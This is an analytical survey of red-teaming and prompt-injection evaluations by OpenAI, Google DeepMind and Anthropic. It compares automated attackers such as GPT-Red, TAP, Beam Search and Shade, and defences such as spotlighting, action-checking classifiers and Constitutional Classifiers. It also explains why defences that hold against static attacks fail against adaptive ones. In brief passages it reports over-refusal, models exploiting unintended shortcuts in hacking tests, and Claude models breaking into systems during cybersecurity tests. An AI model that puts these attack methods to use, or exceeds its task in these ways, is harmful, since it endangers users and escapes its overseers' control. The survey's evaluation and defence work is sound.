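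| Attacks from the 2025 competition | Humans, replayed unchanged | Attacks in the set | 0%, after correcting one grading error |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's August 3 update to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Sol failed about 75 times as often when the attack arrived in a tool's output as when a user typed it in the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the failure rates for indirect attacks on the two cheaper models as 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, so Sol, the flagship, did slightly worse than either.

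In these two rows, an attempt is a single query to the defender. GPT-Red's failed drafts count as attempts, so a long search that ended in one success would produce a very low rate. The 84% for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so comparing it with the 0.05% does not show that failures fell from 84% to almost nothing. A fairer comparison would use the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually broke GPT-5.6, but OpenAI did not include this figure in the post or the paper.

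OpenAI also changed how it graded direct injections. According to its system card, the new grading removes ambiguous cases and is harder to exploit. This probably makes the 0.05% figure more accurate, but it also means the figure isn't directly comparable with results from the older version of the test.

Wallace and colleagues report that the share of fake chain-of-thought attacks resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. On the search and function-call test, the share rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.0% for Sol. OpenAI left the entry for GPT-5.5 blank, so readers cannot tell how much of the last improvement came with GPT-5.6.

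OpenAI published the numbers in stages. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated June 26, had results only for known prompt injections. The July post added the 0.05% figure and said that Sol scored above 97% on several tests of indirect injection in browsing and developer tools. The Hacker News (2026) repeated both figures. OpenAI's post leaves out the 3.77% figure and the held-out tests in which GPT-5.6 failed far more often. Someone who read only the post would think much better of the model than someone who also read the paper and the updated system card.

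The figures may also go out of date quickly. OpenAI added the GPT-Red results to the July system card on August 3. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a further system card dated August 6, announced an updated version of Sol for paying ChatGPT users, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. Both versions have the same name, but results for one do not automatically apply to the other.

### Grading a model with the attacker that trained it

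OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red to measure how robust GPT-5.6 had become. This is circular, so a low failure rate has two possible explanations. GPT-5.6 may have learned not to follow instructions in text from strangers, in which case it should resist other attackers too. Or it may have learned to recognise the kinds of attack GPT-Red uses, in which case an attacker using other kinds could still succeed.

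Ye and colleagues similarly distinguish between models that perceive where text came from and models that have memorised known attacks. They argue that current defences mostly rely on memorisation, citing models that score almost perfectly on standard tests but fail against people who adapt their attacks.

GPT-Red is a better test than a fixed list of attacks because it can write new ones and adjust them to GPT-5.6. A model that had only memorised old attacks might well fail. But OpenAI had prepared GPT-5.6 for GPT-Red, which had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A successor trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

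Wallace and colleagues tried to address the problem with several held-out tests. In one, they ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks out of GPT-5.6's training.

GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, depending on the category. It had never seen these attacks, so it must have learned something more general than a list of forbidden texts. The team chose some of the attacks for their strength, so the rates don't estimate everyday risk. The team also warns that grading errors and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible. Still, nearly half the attacks in the worst category succeeded, so it would be hard to call the model secure.

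These tests vary the strength of the attacks and the tasks, but they do not show how GPT-5.6 would do against a different kind of attacker. The paper's best evidence on that comes from the set of human attacks from the 2025 competition, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them once the team had corrected a grading error. It also did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, an older set of attacks from an online game. People wrote both sets, so GPT-5.6 can't have passed merely by recognising GPT-Red's style. But the attacks were fixed, so the attackers could not see GPT-5.6's responses and try again.

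A stronger test would use an attacker that had no part in training GPT-5.6 and could adapt to it. OpenAI could have given GPT-5.5 the same query tool and had it attack GPT-5.6, or held a new competition for human attackers. Neither the post nor the paper reports such a test. TechRepublic says independent testing is still needed to find out how well the results carry over to other applications.

The software developer Simon Willison offers some informal evidence from outside the companies. He describes a challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to get an email assistant to leak a secret, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, not GPT-5.6. Willison thinks the AI companies' training does seem to make these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. The same conclusion seems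 sensible for OpenAI's results, since a failure rate of a few percent is a large improvement but far too high for an agent that can move money.

### "6x fewer failures"

In the July post, OpenAI also claims that Sol had "6x fewer failures" on its hardest direct injection benchmark than its best production model from "just four months earlier", but it does not name the earlier model.

The dates suggest that this was an older model than GPT-5.5, perhaps GPT-5.4. Four months before the post would be the middle of March, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated April 23, less than three months before the post. OpenAI may have been counting loosely, though, so the model could still be GPT-5.5, the one just before GPT-5.6.

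OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red for several releases, so how much the latest release improved depends on the baseline. A sixfold improvement over GPT-5.5 would have come from a single release. If the baseline was GPT-5.4, some of the improvement may have come with GPT-5.5.

The post also does not name the benchmark or give the two failure rates. A sixfold drop could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, and only the second would leave a model that rarely fails. Without the rates, the claim adds little to the other results.

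### Whether the extra robustness had a cost

A model can become harder to attack by doing less. OpenAI acknowledges this in the post and says it tested general capabilities and over-refusal (refusing legitimate requests). It concludes that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected" but gives no numbers. Wallace and colleagues also say they set out to measure over-refusal, but their paper gives no results for it.

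OpenAI's system card reports that Sol scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, while GPT-5.5 scored 51.8. The two models scored almost the same on a broader health test. These results make it unlikely that OpenAI made Sol more robust by making it generally less capable.

However, OpenAI's results cannot rule out that training on GPT-Red's attacks made GPT-5.6 worse in some respects. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.5 in many ways, and improvements from other training could hide any decline. To measure the effect, OpenAI would need to train two versions of the same model, one with GPT-Red's attacks and one without, and publish both sets of scores.

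General tests might also miss the most likely kind of over-refusal. Suppose the office worker tells the email assistant to do whatever a colleague's message asks. The instructions are in an email, as they would be in an attack, but the user wants the assistant to follow them. A model trained heavily against planted instructions may refuse. OpenAI says it designed its own over-refusal tasks, which may include cases like this one. If it published a few of them with their scores, readers could judge how well they test for this kind of over-refusal.

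### Jailbreaks and the 700,000 GPU hours

Nearly all the improvements that OpenAI attributes to GPT-Red are in resistance to prompt injection. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks over several turns. The OpenAI system card reports that Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 on difficult jailbreaks in which the attacker adapts during a conversation. OpenAI ran this test without the additional safeguards in its products, and it describes the results as directional rather than definitive. There is no evidence in these results that the large gains against prompt injection carried over to jailbreaks.

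In the GPT-Red prompt injection tests that OpenAI added to the system card, the attacker controlled a single message, so the 0.05% and 3.77% figures do not measure how well GPT-5.6 would resist an attack spread over several messages.

OpenAI also reports that it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests. A GPU is a type of chip that runs AI models, and a single one would need about 80 years to do this much work. OpenAI includes the figure among its most important points for readers in both the June and July versions of the system card.

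The size of the search measures effort, and on its own it gives readers very little information about safety. A search this large could find hundreds of jailbreaks, or it could find none, either because the model is robust or because the search method is poor. To interpret the figure, readers would need to know how many jailbreaks the search found, how many still worked after OpenAI's fixes, and whether the search could find jailbreaks that experts already knew about.

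## Google DeepMind's paper on attacking Gemini

Google DeepMind described its automated attacks on Gemini in a May 2025 white paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, fourteen months before OpenAI announced GPT-Red. Its framework continuously runs adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini. The team also tried a range of defences and published the failures as well as the successes, which OpenAI's accounts mostly do not do. The company's blog post, *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), summarises the work for general readers.

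### The email test

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family of that name, describes the main test, which closely resembles the example of the office worker's email assistant. An attacker sends the user an email meant to make Gemini send the user's secrets to an address that the attacker controls. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends them and fails if Gemini follows only the user's instructions and gives a simple summary of the email.

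The threat model is clear because the attacker has one goal and one place to insert text, and it is easy to tell whether the secrets were sent. The definition is less clear about how to count a model that refuses to summarise the email at all. OpenAI's reward for its defenders would have counted that refusal as a failure.

The test is also much narrower than OpenAI's, in which GPT-Red pursued many different goals in its attacks on browsers, coding agents and connected services. A model could learn never to send private data to strangers and still follow an emailed instruction to delete tomorrow's appointments.

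### Three ways to search for an attack

The technical report gives results for three automated methods of finding injections that work:

- Actor Critic uses a model to write injections in ordinary language and makes them more persuasive with each round.
- Beam Search mainly looks for random tokens that make an attack succeed, so its injections may contain strings that mean nothing to a human reader.
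- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) also writes in ordinary language but uses more creative scenarios, such as role-playing.

According to Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, a TAP attacker sees only the target's text output, while an Actor Critic attacker can also see probability scores, much like the token likelihoods that GPT-Red often received. Other researchers designed TAP to make models break content rules, for example by producing hate speech, and Google adapted it to security violations.

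The level of access TAP needs is the easiest for a real attacker to get. Someone with a Gemini account could send emails to their own mailbox and read the replies.

The technical report gives the success rate of each method's most successful injection. OpenAI's rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 is not comparable, because it counts every failed draft as an attempt. Google's measure is more useful for judging danger, because a real attacker who found one good injection would stop using the ones that failed.

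### Newer models are not always safer

A more capable model may be better at following instructions, including a stranger's, even if it is also better at telling them from the user's.

Google got mixed results when it compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. Actor Critic succeeded substantially less often against the newer model, and Beam Search noticeably less often. TAP's success rate rose by 16.2%, though it was already very high against the older model. *Gemini 2.5* concludes only that the 2.0 models were becoming more resilient to "some classes" of prompt injection.

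If Google had tested with Beam Search alone, the newer model would have looked like a clear improvement. But TAP did better against it, and TAP needs less access than Actor Critic. The comparison is between two small models from one company, so it is weak evidence about how capability and security are related in general. Still, it shows that a developer can't assume an upgrade will make an assistant harder to attack, and that testing with a single method can hide a weakness.

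### Why the first defences failed

The team tested defences of its own and defences that other researchers had proposed. Some change the prompt, and others check the data going into the model or the response coming out.

| Defence | What it does |
|---|---|
| In-context learning | Shows the model examples of injections and of how to respond to them |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions |
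| Paraphrasing | Rewords outside text, which may break a carefully worded attack |
| Classifiers | Use a separate model to flag suspicious text |
| Self-reflection | Asks the model to check for signs of an attack |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects text that a language model finds very improbable |

These defences significantly reduced the success rate of attacks that did not adapt. Some defences that had done well, such as spotlighting and self-reflection, became much less effective when the attacks could adapt to them. Google DeepMind concludes that testing only against static attacks "offers a false sense of security".

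The difference comes from when the team searches for attacks. In a static test, the team collects attacks that work on an undefended model, then switches on the defence and retries them. Many fail because nobody wrote them with that defence in mind. In an adaptive test, the search starts again with the defence on, and the attacker learns which drafts the defence stops and writes others.

A perplexity filter is a simple example. It should be good at catching the random tokens that Beam Search finds, because they look nothing like normal writing. It should be much worse at catching an injection from TAP, which may read like an ordinary email. An attacker who notices the filter can respond by writing more fluently. A developer who tested the filter only against random tokens would probably think it worked very well.

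The result supports the warning from Vassilev and colleagues that new defences often look strong until someone designs an attack for them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got a perfect score on the human attacks from the 2025 competition, but that test was static. Google's experience suggests that such a score could fall considerably if the attackers could respond to the new model.

### Training Gemini on the attacks

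Google DeepMind also trained Gemini itself to resist these attacks, a process it calls "model hardening". The automated attacker generated effective injections aimed at sensitive information, and Google DeepMind put them into a large set of realistic scenarios. It then fine-tuned Gemini on those scenarios to ignore the planted instruction and do what the user had asked. OpenAI later used much the same method, known as adversarial training, with the Atlas browser and GPT-5.6.

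According to Google DeepMind, the training significantly lowered the attack success rate without significantly affecting the model's performance on normal tasks. The company calls Gemini 2.5 its "most secure model family to date". The blog post does not give the success rates before and after training, so readers cannot tell from the post alone whether the attacks became rare or just less common. "Most secure to date" also compares Gemini 2.5 with Google's earlier models, and TAP's success rate against one of those was extremely high.

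Google's evaluation has a circularity similar to the one in OpenAI's work, because the attacker that supplied the training data is part of the framework Google uses to measure progress. Google's attacks adapt to the model, which makes memorisation less likely to succeed, and the three methods are quite different. Attackers outside Google may still use methods that the framework lacks.

Google DeepMind acknowledges that no model is completely immune and that determined attackers might find new weaknesses. Its stated aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive, and it recommends combining a hardened model with classifiers and with safeguards in the surrounding system.

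### What Google disclosed and what it kept

The paper's account of failed defences is probably its most valuable part for other developers. A company planning to rely on spotlighting could learn from it that the method is not enough, without spending months finding out. OpenAI's Atlas post describes a successful attack and OpenAI's response, but not which defences OpenAI tried and abandoned.

Google was also fairly open about its threat model, disclosing what the attacker wants, where the attacker's text goes, what counts as success and what access some of the methods assume. At least one of the methods came from published research, so another laboratory could build a similar framework without access to Google's models.

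Google did not release the framework or the data it used for training. Outsiders could therefore repeat the general experiment on another model but could not check Google's figures for Gemini. The results also cover models from 2024 and 2025, which Google has since replaced, so they are better evidence about testing methods than about Gemini's current security.

The paper leaves out the safeguards that surround Gemini in Google's products. Google (2025) described them in a separate post in June. In one example, a user asks Gemini to summarise a file in Google Docs, and the system detects suspicious content, removes the response and notifies the user. An attack that works on the model alone might fail against this system. Google also lists its testing methods in the post, including manual and automated red teams, events for outside researchers, and a programme that pays for vulnerability reports.

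### The agent in Chrome

In December 2025, Google explained how it planned to protect a new agent in its Chrome browser. The agent can click and type on websites where the user is logged in, so the potential harm is much greater than in the email test. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) has one paragraph on automated attacks.

The Chrome team's system generates malicious websites in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and checks whether they can derail the agent. It starts with attacks written by security researchers and uses language models to produce more. The team prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, such as those in advertisements or social media posts, and those that could do lasting harm, such as by making payments or stealing passwords. After engineering changes, the team measures the attack success rate to see whether the agent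 has become easier to attack.

Parker does not publish any of these rates or describe an attack that succeeded. The post also does not explain how the language models expand the original set of attacks, beyond saying that the team adapted a technique for browser agents. Because people wrote the original attacks, the range of attacks the system produces may depend heavily on what those people thought of. OpenAI's post about Atlas, published two weeks later, also gives no success rates, but it includes a detailed example and explains how OpenAI trains the attacker.

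The Chrome post has far more to say about defence. Google uses spotlighting and trains Gemini on known attacks, although DeepMind had found seven months earlier that spotlighting became much less effective against attacks that adapted to it. The Chrome team therefore added protections that do not depend on the main model recognising an attack:

- A separate model checks each action the agent proposes and can veto it. It sees only information about the action, never the web page, so text planted on the page can't reach it directly.
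- The browser limits which websites the agent may use for a given task. Under the full design, it would also hide unrelated parts of a page, such as banner advertisements from other sites.
- The agent asks the user before it visits certain sensitive sites or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to pause before a purchase or a message.

Suppose a product review tells the agent to email the user's bank details to a stranger. Even if the agent tries to comply, the checking model should detect that the email is unrelated to buying a T-shirt. The website limits may also block the action, and the user may get a chance to refuse it. An attacker has to get past several obstacles, some of which work by fixed rules that persuasive text can't override.

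This seems a sensible response to the failures in the DeepMind paper, but the post includes no measurements of how well it works. Parker acknowledges that the team first released a simpler version of the website limits, which tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act, because it wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks. A later post from Google Cloud describes the same checking model and website limits.

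Google invites outsiders to attack the finished product and offers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries. Researchers can thus test the full system, including its safeguards, which they could not do with the framework in the paper. However, a reward programme collects reports of individual flaws and does not measure how often attacks work.

### Gemini 3 and later models

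Google's safety documents for its newer models are longer in some respects but less informative about automated attacks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) covers four areas of severe risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; AI research; and harmful manipulation. It also includes exploratory tests for misalignment. Most of this is about what Gemini could do or help someone else do, and prompt injection is not one of the four areas.

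The report describes Google's hacking tests in detail. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6. The team made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. Google also reports that Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 and could not complete any of 13 newer, more realistic challenges. A prompt injection result with this much detail would be far easier to interpret than a statement that protection had improved significantly.

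Other parts of the report are vaguer. Outside testers used about 75,000 prompts to study whether malicious actors could use the model for purposes such as radicalisation. The report calls the rate of overtly harmful responses "low" without giving a number.

Google's model cards, the shorter documents for each release, are even harder to use for comparisons over time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* presents content safety results as increases or decreases in percentage terms compared with an earlier model. As with OpenAI's "6x fewer failures", readers can't tell how often the model fails. According to the card, these results come from automated evaluations, not red teaming. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card uses the same wording and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for an explanation of the approach.

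Readers can't work out the missing levels by adding up the changes from one card to the next. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* says that Google had improved its evaluations and that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Better tests are a good reason to give up comparability, but Google could have kept it by running the older model on the new test and publishing both scores.

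In a later post about prompt injection in Workspace, its office software, Google says it looks for new attacks through internal and external programmes, including human red teams that simulate adversaries. Google's general safety page repeats the claim, from the 2025 work on Gemini 2.5, that automated red teaming "significantly" increased Gemini's protection.

Users can't infer from that claim how well Gemini 3 would resist attacks. In an outside test of agents, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 40.4% of the time against GPT-5.2, even though the attacker had practised on GPT-5.1.

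## Anthropic's attack rates and its public jailbreak challenge

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes many more attack success rates than Google. Its recent system cards break the rates down by the kind of tool an agent uses, the number of attempts the attacker gets and whether Anthropic's extra safeguards are on. Anthropic discloses much less about how the attackers work, so its reports are more useful for judging Claude than for building a similar attack system.

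### How 1.4% became 16.7%

In August 2025, Anthropic began piloting a Chrome extension that lets Claude act in a user's browser. When the agent acted without asking for approval, prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time, and new safety measures cut the rate to 11.2%. Willison (2025) called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such an agent could be a good idea without fully reliable protection.

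Three months later, Anthropic published new results for the extension, using an in-house attacker it calls "Best-of-N". The attacker tries and combines many injection techniques already known to work, and it had 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Model | Model alone | With the old safeguards | With the new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
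| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The rates cover only attacks that each model encountered, so an injection on a page the agent never opened does not count. The safeguards are classifiers that scan outside content for injections, plus a step that changes the model's behaviour when they find one. The safeguards made more difference than the choice of model, as Sonnet 4 with the new ones failed much less often than Opus 4.5 without them.

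Anthropic rounded the best result to 1% and wrote that this "still represents meaningful risk". But the post does not give the share of environments in which at least one of the 100 attempts worked, so the successes may have come from most environments or from only a few.

Another test of Opus 4.5 did count repeated attempts. It used a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the 2025 competition behind OpenAI's comparison with humans. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%. The 63% doesn't contradict the 1.4%, because the attacks were different and the two figures measure different things. But for a user whose agent reads emails from strangers every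 day, the rate after many attempts is probably more relevant.

Anthropic later repeated its browser test on newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, none of the attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without the extra safeguards. Because the test could not show which of these models resisted attacks better, Anthropic replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

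On the new test, the best safeguards available in November 2025 reduced the success rate of attacks that reached Opus 4.5 only slightly, from 17.6% to 16.7%. On the old test, the same safeguards had cut the rate from 8.0% to 1.4%.

Some of the test conditions had also changed. Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, and had to replace the model that graded the results. The new grading produces fewer false positives, so if anything it should have lowered the rate. The rate was most likely higher because the attacks were better.

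Anthropic made this useful correction voluntarily. It suggests that the November figure mostly measured how well Claude and its safeguards handled the techniques Anthropic had collected by then. Google DeepMind had found the same weakness in static tests, but Anthropic's attacker was supposed to be adaptive. An attacker that only recombines known techniques may not adapt enough to find the techniques that matter.

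### Coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, has much fuller figures. Anthropic tested the model as a coding agent, as an agent that operates a computer through its screen, and as a browser agent. For each, the card gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. These are the results with extended thinking:

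| Agent | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Attacks on the coding and computer-use agents succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt, but the successes were spread very differently across scenarios. In the coding test, roughly 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, across a third of the scenarios. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario, where the attacker's success rate was about 7.5%. Anthropic could perhaps fix the weakness in that scenario, whereas the coding agent has a small weakness in many scenarios.

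The browser agent failed in a smaller share of scenarios than the coding agent, but its attacker had only ten attempts at each scenario. With 200 attempts, the attacker would probably have succeeded in more of them.

A model can resist attacks well when using one kind of tool and poorly when using another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood every attack in a coding test, with 200 attempts and no added safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those two rates correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and the Opus 5 test also had 14 computer-use scenarios. If the scenarios are the same, Opus 5 did far better, failing in only one.

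### The zero for browsing

The Opus 5 result that drew the most attention was the 0% attack rate for browsing. The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports.

The zero result depends on "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which has two layers. Probes inspect the results of each tool call and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. A separate classifier blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them. It compares each proposed action with the user's request, much like the checking model that Google described for Chrome, so it can stop an attack that the probes miss.

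Most of the protection seems to have come from auto mode. Without safeguards, attacks against the older Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, and at least once in 81 of the 129 scenarios. With auto mode on, only one attempt in 1,290 succeeded, which made Opus 4.8 almost as safe in this test as a model that is much harder to fool.

Even so, by a standard statistical rule of thumb, no failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with failure in around 2% of similar scenarios. The card also does not specify whether the red-teamers wrote their attacks with auto mode on. If they wrote them against unprotected models, this was only a static test of auto mode. Attackers who could study auto mode might find a harmful action that looks like part of the user's request.

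Anthropic's newer safeguards did let a few attacks through against another model, Fable 5. In the post on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic reports a 0.3% attack success rate with both the probes and the classifier on. It checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

The card's browser results also omit how often auto mode blocks an action the user wanted, so readers can't tell how much usefulness Anthropic gave up for the extra security.

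### The attacker from Gray Swan

For the coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Anthropic says Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and insights from human attackers to get better at exploiting a model. The card contains little more than this about how Shade works, and OpenAI disclosed far more about GPT-Red.

The two tests used Shade, Gray Swan's attacker, differently. For computer use, it optimised its attacks directly on the test scenarios. For coding, it practised on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, but against earlier models, and Anthropic then applied the result to the new ones. Shade might have broken more than 13 scenarios if it had practised against Opus 5.

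Anthropic calls its threat model "deliberately permissive", because real attackers usually don't know exactly how someone has set up an agent, and they are more likely to be detected if they make hundreds of attempts. This is a fair point about a criminal who targets one company's private system, but it is less reassuring for a popular product, since an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on their own account.

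Using another company's attacker avoids some of the circularity in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6. Shade is less likely to miss the same weaknesses as Anthropic's own automated attackers. Gray Swan also has a commercial reason to make Shade strong, because customers would have little use for an attacker that rarely finds anything.

This is still Anthropic's own evaluation, even though the attacker came from outside. Anthropic chose the tool, decided which results to publish and wrote the account of them. Gray Swan works with Anthropic, so it has some reason to keep the company happy. Readers also can't be sure how well Anthropic separates testing from training, because it trains Claude on a growing library of attacks, some from outside red-teamers. In the card, Anthropic states that Claude never saw the browser environments in training, but it makes no similar statement about the Shade scenarios.

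Anthropic has published unflattering findings. Six days after the Opus 5 card, for example, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Such disclosures make it less likely that the company routinely hides bad results, but outsiders still depend on what it chooses to publish.

Anthropic's earlier system cards also reported on a live bounty in which outside participants attacked the latest model. Anthropic has less control over this kind of test because the participants choose how to attack. When it released Opus 5, Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for that model and promised to add the results later, so customers had to decide whether to use the model before those results were available.

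The bounty also matters because Anthropic does not think automated attackers are good enough on their own. Anthropic claimed in its November 2025 post that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attack vectors", but gave no data to support this. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with humans seems to suggest the opposite, but it did not test which is better at inventing new kinds of attack.

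### A comparison with other companies' models

The Opus 5 card also reports results on a newer benchmark, which Gray Swan built with a broader group: Anthropic, other developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Human participants looked for attacks in 28 new scenarios, and the benchmark uses 1,130 that worked well across several models. The table shows how likely an attacker is to succeed within 15 attempts.

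| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

These results raise doubts about OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6. Sol is barely better than GPT-5.5 on this benchmark, despite its training on GPT-Red's attacks. Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, did slightly better than Sol against GPT-Red's indirect injections but far worse here. Resistance to GPT-Red does not seem to carry over very well to attacks written by people, although GPT-5.6 did resist all the human attacks OpenAI replayed from the 2025 competition.

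The comparison calls for caution because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and published a result in which its own models win. The attacks are also fixed, and Anthropic does not say in the card whether it had trained Claude on any of them. But the test may have favoured Anthropic's rivals in one respect, because Anthropic ran Claude without extra safeguards and tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some.

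### Progress from one release to the next

Claude has not become steadily harder to attack. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score in its coding test, but Shade later broke Opus 4.8 in 38 of 40 coding scenarios when extended thinking was off. Shade may have improved between the tests, so the figures don't prove that the model got worse. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, did read that model's system card as showing "some backsliding on prompt injections". He thought the likely cause was that Anthropic had removed some training to avoid making the model dishonest.

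The rankings also vary with the test. Mythos 5 was among the Claude models most resistant to attack in coding and on the Gray Swan benchmark, but without safeguards it failed in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios. Sonnet 5 had the lowest failure rate in the browser test but the highest of the four Claude models on the benchmark. Extended thinking made Opus 4.8 much harder to attack as a coding agent and much easier to attack as a browser agent. A customer choosing a model therefore needs the result for the tool and settings they plan to use.

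The most recent releases appear to continue the improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions only the improved resistance to prompt injection in its safety summary. It adds that outside evaluators, including METR, tested the model before release.

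Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, followed in October. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's top models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, and most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through the screen. People often use cheap models for large volumes of routine work, such as sorting email, so even a low failure rate could allow many successful attacks.

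### The public jailbreak challenge

In early 2025, Anthropic had already tried a more open kind of test on Constitutional Classifiers, a jailbreak defence that checks both what a user sends and what the model replies. Anthropic trained the system on synthetic examples that language models had generated from a written set of rules about allowed and forbidden content. Its main purpose was to stop universal jailbreaks, which work every time. These are much more dangerous than a method that works only once, because someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need answers to many questions.

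Anthropic first ran a private bounty for a universal jailbreak of the system, and nobody found one. In February 2025 it invited the public to attack a newer version of the system in a challenge with eight levels, each with a question the system was supposed to block. Within about a week, several participants had passed all eight levels, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The public challenge showed that a universal jailbreak existed, which the private bounty had not. An automated test with a large set of synthetic jailbreaks could not have settled whether one existed either, because it measures the share of attacks that get through, and a system can block nearly all of them while one reliable method remains. That share no longer describes the danger once somebody finds the method, because they can use it repeatedly or pass it on.

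The private bounty and the public challenge tested different versions of the system, so the difference in results does not show that the bounty participants missed something. The bounty prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic adjusted the public version to refuse fewer, which may have made it easier to break. Although the private result was the more impressive of the two, it was therefore weak evidence about the system Anthropic wanted to use.

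A public challenge is also harder to report selectively. A company that tests a model in private can wait for the result before deciding whether to mention the test. The public knew about Anthropic's challenge while it was running, and participants could have announced their success themselves. Anthropic did still write the questions and judge the answers.

In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, which judges each reply together with the request behind it and sends only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more computation. By July, Anthropic's listed protections against chemical and biological misuse of Opus 5 included real-time classifiers, a bounty programme and ways to respond quickly to new jailbreaks. Preparing for new jailbreaks suggests that the company expects people to keep finding them.

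Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards involve the same trade-off between security and usefulness as the two versions in 2025. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to make its classifiers block fewer harmless requests. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Outside researchers have since attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with automated jailbreaks covering 7,826 harmful requests, and used a panel of three other models to check each apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Most of the successful attacks came from attackers that revised their attempts based on the model's replies.

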